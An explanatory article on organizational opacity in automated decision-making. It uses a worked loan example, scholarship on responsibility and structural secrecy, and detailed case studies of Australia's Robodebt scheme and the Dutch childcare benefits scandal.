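# Organizational opacity in automated decisions

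## What organizational opacity is and how it differs from an unexplained model output

Organizational opacity occurs when people understand each part of a decision separately, but nobody can work out how the parts together led to a particular result. The parts might be a data file, a statistical model, a supplier's software and a manager's rule. Organizational opacity differs from the better-known problem of explaining an AI model's output because it can arise even when every part is simple arithmetic. The term has no settled origin or single definition.

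Suppose a lender publishes its rule for small loans. An applicant's score is twice her monthly income in hundreds of euros, minus 10 for each missed payment, and the lender approves anyone whose score reaches the threshold. The lender refuses an applicant, and some months later she asks why. Her file now lists a monthly income of 3,000 euros, no missed payments and a threshold of 55. Her score on these figures is 60, so the lender would now approve her.

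At least three different events could explain the refusal. The data broker that supplies the lender with credit records may have listed a missed payment at the time and removed it since, which would give a score of 50. Her income field may have been blank, and the lender's data team may have filled in 2,500 euros, which would also give 50. Or a manager may have temporarily set the threshold at 65, so that a correct score of 60 fell short.

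The arithmetic is easy to check in all three cases, but the consequences depend on which one happened. If the broker made a mistake, it has to correct its files, and other lenders may have turned the applicant down because of the same entry. If the data team filled in a default income, everyone who left that field blank was treated the same way. If a manager raised the threshold, the data were correct, and the applicant's complaint is that the lender published one rule and applied another.

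### Pathways and reconstruction

The full sequence of data, model versions, settings, rules and human choices that led to one outcome is its decision pathway. It helps to write the pathway as a chain of functions:

rₖ = fₖ(rₖ₋₁, uₖ)

Each step k applies a function to the previous step's result, rₖ₋₁, and any outside input, uₖ (a broker's entry, a default value, a manager's setting), to produce a new result. The last result is the decision. Every function and outside input needs a date or version number because both change. The applicant has last spring's outcome but only today's inputs, which may differ from those used in the decision.

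Reconstruction means using the surviving evidence to narrow the possible histories to one. In the loan case, three things are in doubt, and each has two possible values, which makes eight combinations: no missed payments or one, an income of 3,000 or 2,500, and a threshold of 55 or 65. Only the combination in today's file leads to approval, so the refusal alone leaves seven: the three simple histories, plus four in which more than one thing had changed. A dated entry from the broker showing no missed payment reduces the seven to three. A dated copy of the income field showing 3,000 then leaves only the raised threshold, even if the manager kept no note of raising it.

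One saved number could have served the same purpose. If the lender had stored a score of 60 with the refusal, only the raised threshold would explain it. A stored score of 50 would have helped less, since four of the seven histories produce it. Storing a score takes almost no effort, though a lender may have reasons not to want it on record.

Elimination can give the wrong answer if the list of candidates is incomplete. If a programmer had for one week deployed a formula that deducted 20 points from everybody, the reasoning above would wrongly blame the manager. A careful investigator therefore also looks for direct evidence of the threshold. A complete reconstruction is often unnecessary, however. An applicant who only wants to know whether to pursue the broker can stop once the broker's role is the same in every remaining history.

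### Four ways in which reconstruction fails

It is useful to separate four situations: dispersed, withheld, lost and undecided. These are working labels and not established terms.

Records are dispersed when they exist but nobody has linked them. The broker files its entries by customer number, the data team files its corrections by application number, and the manager announced the new threshold in an email. Each of them could answer a question about their own part, but the applicant has no one with both access to all three records and a reason to spend an afternoon linking them.

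Withheld records exist, but a contract, a trade secret or a privacy rule prevents someone from linking them, or the holder refuses to share them. For example, a broker may decline to tell a lender what it listed last spring. Extra work won't link these records unless someone has the legal power to compel disclosure.

If the broker overwrites its entries every month, or the data team's script fills in blank incomes without marking them, the evidence is lost and a court order cannot recover it. The only remedy is to arrange, before the decision, for the evidence to be kept.

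In the undecided case, suppose all the logs survive and show that the broker listed a missed payment and the manager had set the threshold at 65. Reversing either change alone would not have altered the outcome. Without the missed payment, the score would have been 60, still below 65, and with the threshold back at 55, the score of 50 would still have fallen short. The sequence of events is now known, but further logs cannot resolve the remaining question of attribution, which means assigning an outcome, or a share of it, to a particular actor or step.

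When records have been lost, organizational opacity is largely a matter of bad record-keeping. But the broker, the data team and the manager can each keep perfect records and still leave the applicant without an answer, because nobody has the job of connecting them. Dispersed records also become lost ones if nobody connects them before one of the three clears out old files.

### Why explaining the model is a separate problem

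Technical opacity is the difficulty of explaining why a single model produced a given output from a given input. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, the legal scholar Strandburg (2019) attributes it to the complicated ways machine-learning models combine many input features. With deep learning, even the developers may find the mapping from input to output difficult or impossible to interpret.

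Researchers have built many tools to explain model outputs. They include feature attribution (how much each input contributed to the output), counterfactual explanations (what change in the input would have altered the output), surrogate models (simpler models that imitate the complicated one) and explanations by example, as Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) note in *Transparency as Answerability*. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that data scientists have rigorous ways of interpreting opaque models, that disclosing a system's objectives or training data also permits real scrutiny, and that people exaggerate how far technical opacity rules out useful disclosure. Brännström and colleagues, who propose a formal framework for transparency and apply it to a municipality's recruitment tool, are more cautious. They point out that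 an explanation produced after the fact can satisfy its audience without being grounded in how the system actually reached its decision.

None of this helps the refused applicant, whose lender uses a formula that needs no explaining. Brännström and colleagues, writing about hiring, treat "Why was the candidate rejected?" as a question about a process rather than an algorithm. They propose calling a system transparent to someone to the degree that it can answer that person's legitimate questions. They separate questions that can be answered from the structure of the process from those that require the trace of a particular run, and relate this to Creel's term "run transparency", which means knowledge of a program as executed on one occasion. The loan applicant can learn from the published rule how a missed payment affects a score, but she needs the trace of her own case to learn whether one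 affected hers.

An organization can also reconstruct a decision that relied on a function it does not understand. To do so, it needs to know which function ran, in which version and on which input. A hospital can establish the whole sequence if it has kept the scan, the version of the neural network that read it, the network's output and the doctor's decision. It may still not know what in the image led the network to flag the scan.

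| | Pathway can be reconstructed | Pathway cannot be reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| **Model explained** | The lender's formula, with dated logs of the broker's entry, the income field and the threshold | The same formula, with only today's file |
| **Model not explained** | A neural network flags a scan, and the hospital has kept the image, the model version, the output and the doctor's decision | A shop's cameras send faces to an outside recognition service, which has since replaced its model, and nobody logged the version |

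In practice, the two problems make each other worse. Strandburg describes decision systems that divide the work among agenda setters, who fix the goals, rulemakers, who turn the goals into criteria, and adjudicators, who apply the criteria to cases. They need explanations from one another just to coordinate. An adjudicator who receives a score from an inscrutable tool cannot tell whether the score already reflects some circumstance, and so cannot sensibly decide whether to depart from it.

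Solving the technical problem for each component would not solve it for the whole decision process. Brännström and colleagues warn against what Selbst and co-authors named the "framing trap", the mistake of treating a model's accuracy or fairness score as if it described the entire decision process around the model. Explanations can also lose accuracy when people combine them. The public debate has largely treated the opacity of algorithms as the central problem. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022), the philosopher Johnson argues that this focus, though not misguided, has crowded out harder questions about who must answer to whom, by what standards and with what sanctions.

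### Many hands

The oldest of the ideas behind organizational opacity is about government officials, not computers. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that because many officials contribute in many ways to a policy, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for it to any one of them. He called this the problem of many hands. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the organization collectively. Thompson rejected both as distortions and argued that officials should answer personally, according to what they caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

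Causation is the difficult part, as the undecided loan case shows. On the ordinary test, a person's act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither the broker's act nor the manager's passes that test, since each can point to the other. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the excuse from alternative cause: if I hadn't done it, someone else would have. If we accept the excuse from one person, we must accept it from all the others, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson instead adopts a test from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, which counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. By that standard, the broker and the manager both caused the refusal, though the standard does not determine how to divide the blame between them.

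Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that conclusions like Thompson's, that many hands make responsibility difficult to locate "even in principle", are drawn too quickly, mainly for methodological reasons. That dispute is about how to assign responsibility once the facts are known, but the refused applicant's first problem is establishing those facts.

An investigation can largely reconstruct what happened without attributing responsibility for it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a ten-member commission interviewed hundreds of people, reviewed thousands of documents and published a detailed 567-page account, but deliberately blamed no individual. Thompson finds this puzzling, since a full account looks like a reason to assign responsibility, and cites a co-chair's later admission that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission.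 Thompson would prefer to name in advance independent, knowledgeable overseers who would answer for an organization's design. Thompson concedes that this would involve even more people, though they would have defined duties.

Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and a software industry that owned its products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the argument and describes many hands at four levels. Companies develop software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions; separate groups write separate modules; programs depend on other programs;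 and hardware can fail in ways that look like faults in the code. Computing thus adds components to the "hands" in Thompson's problem, and it may be unclear which component failed even before anyone asks who built it.

Machine learning lengthens the chain further because developers often start from a model that another company has trained, and many people helped build that model. Cooper and colleagues say that an interpretable model may be important but is not sufficient for identifying who should answer for a harm.

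### Secrecy without anyone keeping a secret

Thompson and Nissenbaum ask who is responsible, whereas the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why people in an organization do not know what their colleagues know. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she uses "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure, and its relations with regulators, "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace". Division of labour, hierarchy, distance and specialist language all contribute. Rules meant to spread information also contribute, because they produce paperwork that nobody reads.

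Vaughan's case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its seven astronauts, after NASA launched it in unusual cold in January 1986. The evening before the launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed by telephone whether the cold endangered the rocket boosters. The contractor's engineers advised against launching. The contractor's side then left the line to talk privately, and its administrators reversed the advice. The people at the other two sites never learned that the engineers still objected. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers plotted temperature against booster damage for all launches and found a clear connection. The data had been available before the launch, but the engineers had not made that chart.

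Vaughan found that the managers had followed NASA's rules, although many people had accused them of hiding the danger. She also found that reviewers higher up, faced with a machine of 60 million parts, could challenge only what the working engineers presented to them. Her account adds to the problem of many hands by showing how people can be ignorant of a danger without anyone acting in bad faith. But the reviewers lacked information before a decision, while the applicant lacks it afterwards. Vaughan's own research suggests that researchers can later reconstruct a decision from dispersed records with enough effort. Hers took enormous effort even though a presidential commission had already gathered the records in one place, because the archive held more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents.

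Writing on machine learning has mostly classified opacity differently. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy among the public, and opacity that comes from the characteristics and scale of machine-learning algorithms. The typology is useful because it shows that no single remedy works for every form; teaching people to code, for example, does not reveal a trade secret. The loan case, as first described, fits none of the three, because nobody is hiding anything, the applicant can do the arithmetic, and no machine learning is involved.

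Only withheld records match Burrell's first form well. A later typology, in *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), has a similar category, "shallow opacity", where the party in power could find a justification if it wanted to. Pressure on that party can work. Cofone and Strandburg, for instance, would let strong disparities between social groups trigger a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker could rebut. But this works only if the decision-maker has the answer, and in the loan case even a willing lender may not have it.

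### The accountability horizon

An applicant may not even know whom to ask when a decision involves an AI supply chain, the set of organizations that supply the data, models, software and services used to build and run an AI product. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor cannot "see" along the chain. A firm generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but it may know nothing about the rest. The provider, which builds or supplies a system, often has little idea what its customers do with it. The deployer, which uses the system on people or tasks, usually lacks access to the model and to information about its training and testing.

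The chain may also differ from one run to the next. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, one service detects a face in a video stream and calls a second service to identify the person. This may trigger a third service to record the sighting and raise an alert. If there is no face in the video, the second and third companies are not involved. It may become fully clear who was involved only after the result exists.

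The accountability horizon adds to these earlier ideas. Thompson's officials and Vaughan's engineers worked in structures that someone could chart, but beyond the horizon an investigator does not know whose records to request. The horizon also helps explain why records go missing. Cobbe and colleagues point out that firms may not know what information to keep if they cannot tell who they may one day have to answer to.

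Sources differ on whether the cause of an output can be traced. A review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, concludes that it may be impossible to identify which entity or combination of entities caused a given output. The paper itself mostly describes this as difficult. Cooper and colleagues, discussing harms that arise from pre-trained models, call tracing them "an addressable technical challenge". The loan example suggests that these views can each be right about different cases. Finding the cause takes a minute if the score of 60 was stored. If the score is missing and the broker's old entries are gone, it may well be impossible, and no later advance in method will change that.

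### A loosely used term

None of these writers called their idea "organizational opacity", and similar phrases have several meanings. *Opaque decision-making in organizations* (Mastrogiorgio and Lattanzi, 2023) defines opacity by how intelligible a decision rule is to the person deciding. By that definition, the lender's formula is transparent and there is no opacity left to explain. The paper adds that people in organizations often make rules more opaque on purpose, to gain power from knowing what others do not, which is closer to Burrell's secrecy than to Vaughan's.

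The closest concept to organizational opacity is probably "cross-organisational opacity", one of the hazards in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose AI agents deal with one another. The term means that each organization's logs and monitoring stay within that organization and are not combined by default. This describes records dispersed between firms very well, but the lender's data team and its manager work for the same firm.

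## Robodebt in Australia, a simple calculation inside a long chain of officials

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government tried to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits through a scheme commonly known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law, and the Australian Taxation Office supplied income data. The central calculation was a simple division, so technical opacity played almost no part. Government lawyers had questioned the method before the scheme began, yet it ran for four years. Working out how that had happened took a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence.

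### From tax record to debt collector

Employers tell the tax office how much they paid each worker in a financial year and over what period, which they could give as the whole year. People on benefits declare their earnings to Human Services every fortnight. The department had compared the two sets of figures for years, but it used to treat a mismatch only as a reason to look into a file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), by Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the inquiry, describes how the department then set out to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little work by staff as possible.

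The process began with a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain the mismatch. Staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letter. If the recipient did not reply, gave an explanation that did not account for the mismatch, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the employment period, a step called income averaging. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the department treated the difference as a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty. It recovered the money by cutting current benefits, arranging repayments, taking tax refunds or using debt collectors, and some people first heard of their debt from a collector.

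Simplified rates show what went wrong. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly declares that she earns nothing in that time. Suppose also that people on benefits can earn A$150 a fortnight (the free area) before their benefit falls, and then lose 60 cents for each further dollar (the taper). If her employer has given the whole year as her period of employment, the calculation runs:

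Averaged income: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Supposed overpayment: 0.6 × (1,000 − 150) = A$510 a fortnight

Supposed debt: 13 × 510 = A$6,630

She owes nothing, because her real income in each of those 13 fortnights was zero. With the penalty, the department could demand A$7,293.

The department's figure of A$6,630 would be right if the woman had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hidden it while claiming benefits for half of them. The law based benefits on actual income in each fortnight, and many different sequences of fortnightly income add up to the same annual total. The department assumed that all 26 amounts were equal and left it to the recipient to prove otherwise.

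Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, pointed out in The Conversation that people without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have steady earnings, particularly students, whose academic year straddles two tax years. Human Services had evidence of this from the start. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

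To disprove the average, people usually had to find old payslips. The scheme went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed and others were unhelpful. For some people, the evidence that could have cleared them was gone before the department asked for it. Many former recipients had also moved and may never have seen the letter.

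### How averaging disappeared from the proposal

Staff in Human Services' compliance branch proposed the idea in June 2014. Officials had seldom used averaging before, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been steady. The branch cited a section of the Social Security Act as permission to use it widely. The commission called this a complete misunderstanding, since the section allows averaging only in specific circumstances. In October the two departments discussed the idea at informal meetings without agendas or minutes.

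Social Services then asked its own lawyers, who replied that a debt calculated in this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Cameron Brown, a former director in the department, told the inquiry that the advice was "black and white", and one of the department's lawyers said that nobody had shared it with Human Services, as SBS reported. Human Services still learned the substance of the advice, because Social Services raised the need for new legislation with it throughout January and February 2015, according to LSJ, a legal magazine.

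On 20 January Social Services emailed its objections to Human Services. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for detecting overpayments there, forwarded them to two colleagues, marked "DO NOT FORWARD". By 23 January he had removed all mention of averaging and new legislation from the draft brief for ministers. After more exchanges, a version went to Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister. It included the need to change the law, but a reader could easily miss that averaging was the reason. Morrison signed it on 20 February.

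Within two weeks, officials had turned the brief into a proposal for cabinet. They left out averaging and the legal risk, wrote that no legislation was necessary, and assured cabinet that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The committee had 51 budget proposals to read from the social services portfolio alone, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people involved.

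Holmes compared the two documents and concluded that nobody closely involved could credibly have believed the plan had fundamentally changed. Both provided for 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The department could not have saved that much without averaging.

### Why the warnings did not stop it

In May and June 2015, Human Services tested the process by hand on 2,600 people. About 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed, so the department could expect to average the income of most of the people it wrote to. Officials drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary and most senior official. According to a November 2015 email, Withnell said the brief was "not progressing". The commission could not establish whether someone gave Campbell the results orally instead or kept bad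 news from her.

From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, and by Christmas the media were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors of her concerns in 2016 and wrote directly to Campbell in January 2017. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, explained the flaw in averaging to the minister, Alan Tudge, in December 2016. Tudge dealt with some of its complaints about the website and procedures but did nothing about averaging.

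People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and in several cases its members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. On 8 March 2017 one member ruled that the practice was unlawful. Human Services did not appeal. Its agreement with Social Services said it should pass rulings of this importance on to that department, but it generally corrected the individual debt and ignored the reasoning. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had no way to find out that someone with the same problem had won.

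The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also looked into the scheme in early 2017 and asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department sent a new opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but withheld the one from 2014. Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the brief Morrison had signed, which mentioned new legislation, and the Ombudsman's staff asked Social Services again. The department then sent both opinions, but its officials falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the plan between the two opinions to meet the lawyers' concerns.

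Finn Pratt, the secretary of Social Services, then assured the Ombudsman by letter that the scheme complied with the law. Pratt did not know of the 2014 advice and had not asked whether any advice existed. The Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight and reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the legislation. In reply to critics, ministers and officials went on to cite the report as independent confirmation of what was, in effect, the departments' own assurance.

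Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated the first recipient's debt, hoping to end her case without a ruling. Its lawyers also suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, who advised on 24 September that averaged income data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady income. Renée Leon, by then the department's secretary, took five weeks to tell the minister about the advice and more than six to tell Social Services. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. The second case ended with the court declaring that such data could not establish a debt.

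In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts of A$1.751 billion. In a press conference transcript from the Department of Social Services, Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, said there had been unlawful debts against about 526,000 people; the higher number presumably includes people who had not repaid anything. The government also settled a class action, for A$1.2 billion according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023), a figure that includes refunds and cancelled debts as well as compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Officials had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but by the commission's estimate the scheme cost A$565 million more than it saved.

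### An inquiry with the power to join the records

The inquiry began in August 2022, after a change of government. Under the Royal Commissions Act 1902, it could summon witnesses, question them on oath and demand documents, and anyone who refused risked prosecution. It issued 380 notices demanding information or documents, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. It heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and reported in July 2023. The financial regulator APRA, in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), gives the budget as A$30 million.

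The Royal Commission learned more from documents than from witnesses. It wrote that direct evidence of events was "so lacking" that it had to quote emails and briefs at length to explain its conclusions. Much of its work consisted of comparing documents from different offices, such as the lawyers' advice with the cabinet proposal, or the letter to the Ombudsman with the files it was supposedly based on. Linking these records made most of the official chain clear, from the first written minute to the last debt.

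The remaining gaps mostly concern things that people said but did not write down. In 2017, Human Services hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help repair the scheme. The consultants had nearly finished a critical report when the work stopped. The department paid for the report but never received it. The commission inferred that Campbell had decided against receiving it because its contents would be damaging. Anti-corruption investigators later demanded any record of an instruction to stop the work. The firm produced eight documents, none of which recorded such an instruction.

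The same investigators incidentally tested how complete the royal commission's collection of documents was. Holmes had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The agency at first declined to act. After complaints, its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a different official began an investigation in April 2025. That official heard 39 people over 35 days of private hearings and demanded more files from the two departments. The departments produced 143 documents in response to the first demands, largely duplicates of what the royal commission had already gathered. It therefore seems unlikely that a decisive email remains undiscovered, though nobody can rule it out.

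The sealed chapter stayed secret for more than two and a half years, until the agency quoted its findings in March 2026. Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, then argued that the government could no longer justify keeping the rest from the public.

### Who had the full view?

At least one official, and probably several, knew enough to understand Robodebt as a whole when the decisions of early 2015 were made. This required knowing that the plan still relied on averaging, that Social Services considered this unlawful without new legislation, and that the cabinet proposal mentioned neither fact. The royal commission found that Withnell knew all three. It reached the same conclusion, on weaker evidence, about Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at Human Services, and about Campbell.

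The accounts that officials gave of themselves were often different.

| | Own account | Royal Commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mark Withnell**, general manager, Human Services | Accepted that he had understood Social Services' advice at all times | Deliberately acted to mislead cabinet | Corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 |
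| **Kathryn Campbell**, secretary, Human Services | Called her failure to correct the cabinet proposal an oversight | Knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent | No corrupt conduct |
| **Serena Wilson**, deputy secretary, Social Services | Did not know in 2015 that Human Services would go ahead with averaging | Had no part in misleading cabinet, but avoided asking; later concealed advice from the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 |
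| **Annette Musolino**, chief counsel, Human Services | Had not read a colleague's 2017 advice, because she left it to someone else to collate the replies | Probably read it, and did not give advice that executives did not want | No corrupt conduct |
| **Scott Morrison**, social services minister | Officials had told him that averaging was an established practice | Untrue; he allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking an obvious question | No corrupt conduct |

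The New Daily (2023) reported that Campbell also told a hearing she "did not notice" a major change to the brief, and that ministers had not pressured her to make it. Holmes thought failing to notice the change would have been an extraordinary oversight for someone of Campbell's experience. In a statement quoted by The New Daily, Morrison completely rejected every finding critical of his role.

The two inquiries disagree less than the last column suggests. The anti-corruption commission had to decide whether conduct met a legal definition of corruption, and a person can know that a document is misleading without meeting that definition. The commission did not refer even Withnell and Wilson to prosecutors. It judged that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal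 court.

Wilson's case is the most useful for understanding chosen ignorance. She knew her department's legal objection and had discussed it with Golightly. In March 2015 she received a proposal that no longer mentioned averaging but promised almost the same savings. The royal commission accepted that she did not know what Human Services would do. It also concluded that she refrained from "enquiring too closely" because Human Services resisted her department's advice and the minister wanted the scheme. The commission relied partly on her later conduct, which is weaker evidence than an email from the time would be, since what someone conceals in 2017 mainly shows what they knew in 2017. But it also rejected her claim that she was unaware of averaging until January 2017, because she had attended a meeting in March 2016 at which a Human Services official showed slides about it.

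People who avoid a question rarely leave a record of avoiding it, so their files can look like those of people who had no reason to ask. Marise Payne, the human services minister in 2015, read the same assurance in the cabinet proposal as her colleagues. The commission found that she was entitled to rely on it but that Morrison was not, because he had signed a brief that contradicted it. Investigators could distinguish the two cases only by establishing what else each person had already read. Under Dennis Thompson's approach to many hands, ignorance can reduce an official's responsibility, which gives officials a good reason not to ask unless someone investigates what they already knew.

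Ordinary routines made it easier for officials to stay uninformed. Social Services commonly did not share legal advice unless someone asked, because it feared losing the right to keep the advice confidential. The commission doubted that this made legal sense, since the right belonged to the government as a whole. The tax office supplied the data that started every case, but it did not begin asking how Human Services was using them until late 2016. The government later argued that the tax office had not needed to know precisely. These routines resemble the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan found at NASA. They probably explain much of the ignorance among officials further from the centre, but they cannot explain the false account that officials gave the Ombudsman.

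It also does not explain why the departments claimed for years that they used averaging only as a last resort. The commission found that this made no difference to whether the practice was lawful. The description was also strange because the department used averaging for roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debts between 2017 and 2020, depending on the year. A speaker on Crikey's *Cut Through* podcast (2026) argued that officials had the pilot results and that the claim was "never true".

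### What joining the records could and could not do

The debt notices did not explain the calculation to recipients, and the commission found it virtually impossible to work out from the department's documents what had happened. Human Services had the tax record and the formula, so it could have shown any recipient how it reached its figure, but it could not show what the person had actually earned each fortnight. No inquiry could recover that information either where the payslips were gone. In 2020 the government cancelled or refunded every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging, which required it to know only how each debt had been calculated, not what each person had earned.

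Most of the files on the scheme itself existed and could be found, whereas officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had not recorded their grounds for suspicion. Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations would bring such files together earlier. Departments would attach legal advice to proposals for cabinet, and either finalise draft advice within three months or record why not. The tribunal's successor would publish important first-level decisions on benefits. The government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, according to Services Australia, which replaced Human Services. They deal better with dispersed records than with officials who have the records and do not want to act on them.

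Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had already brought many of the records together without any special powers. She had doubted the scheme since early 2017. In 2018 her department obtained draft advice from the law firm Clayton Utz that income averaging was not a lawful way to determine what people were entitled to. Probably in November, Lumley put the legal opinions on Robodebt, including this one, into a folder with a chronology and gave it to a senior manager, Allyson Essex. Essex told the commission that she had raised the Clayton Utz advice with two senior colleagues. Both denied it, and the commission believed them. Social Services paid the firm's invoice but never had the draft finalised, and the government went on raising debts from averaged income for another year.

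## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the grounds for suspicion were not recorded

The Dutch tax administration (the Belastingdienst) also used to pay benefits, including one that covered much of the cost of childcare. During the 2010s its benefits office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many had to repay sums they could not afford. Most of the families had low incomes, and the accusations fell disproportionately on ethnic minorities, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

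Australian officials left many emails and briefs about Robodebt, but Dutch investigators who asked why the tax administration had suspected a particular person often found that nobody had written the reason down, or that the note had since disappeared.

### From a suspicion to a debt

The benefits office used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning, meaning it could change how it worked without a programmer specifying each change. A high score did not stop anyone's benefit by itself. A member of staff had to check the application by hand, but received no information about why the score was high.

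The tax administration recorded suspicions about named people in a separate database, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, roughly "fraud signalling facility"). Staff across the administration used it from November 2013 to February 2020, and the benefits office was one of three directorates that added entries.

A third part was the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a unit set up in 2013. It looked for organized fraud by intermediaries such as childminding agencies, and suspicion of an agency could lead officials to stop benefits for the parents who used it. The best-known case involved about 300 parents who used the same agency in Eindhoven.

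What made a check so dangerous was the rule for recovering money. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 per cent, so that she receives €9,000 and pays €1,000 herself. Suppose also that she can prove only €900 of her own payments. A proportional rule would base the benefit on proven costs of €9,900:

Benefit due: 0.9 × 9,900 = €8,910

Amount to repay: 9,000 − 8,910 = €90

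The benefits office read the law as all or nothing, and so concluded that she had no right to any benefit for that year and owed €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading for years and changed its position only in October 2019.

Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits office, had objected much earlier, writing in a March 2017 memo that the office had acted reprehensibly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament received the memo only in October 2020. The finance ministry later hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to reconstruct the memo's route through the organization. Because the memo had survived, PwC only had to find out who had received it and when.

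In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice" and criticized judges and parliament as well as officials. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the committee also found that authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it. A second parliamentary inquiry, into anti-fraud policy more broadly, reported in February 2024 and again blamed all three branches of the state.

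### How people got onto the list

The fullest account of the FSV list is *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The authority obtained a copy of the database and questioned the people who had worked with it. It counted 542,284 entries, called signals, on at least 244,273 people. Some dated from 2000, because the tax administration had copied in data from an older system, Dagboek PIT. About 10 per cent of the signals concerned benefits, and most of the rest concerned taxes.

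A signal could be an anonymous tip, a police report, a tax return that automatic selection rules had picked out, or a routine question from a town council about someone's income. The authority estimated that about 1,500 entries concerned victims of fraud. The benefits office entered only the messages it thought worth investigating, about a tenth of those it received, while the directorates for private individuals and small businesses in principle entered every outside tip.

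When a member of staff added a signal about someone, the screen showed how many signals that person already had. An internal document explained that a single tip did not count, but two could be a reason to investigate. But the two tax directorates did not normally record what an investigation had found, so a jealous neighbour's tip still counted after an inspector had looked into it and found nothing.

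The entry form also had a box marked "fraud". Staff in the benefits office sometimes ticked it before anyone had investigated. The directorate for private individuals ticked it by default when it loaded selected tax returns in bulk. One of its staff told the authority that about 80 per cent of these returns had needed correcting, but conceded that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraudulent. The directorate had also assumed that nothing would be done with the tick.

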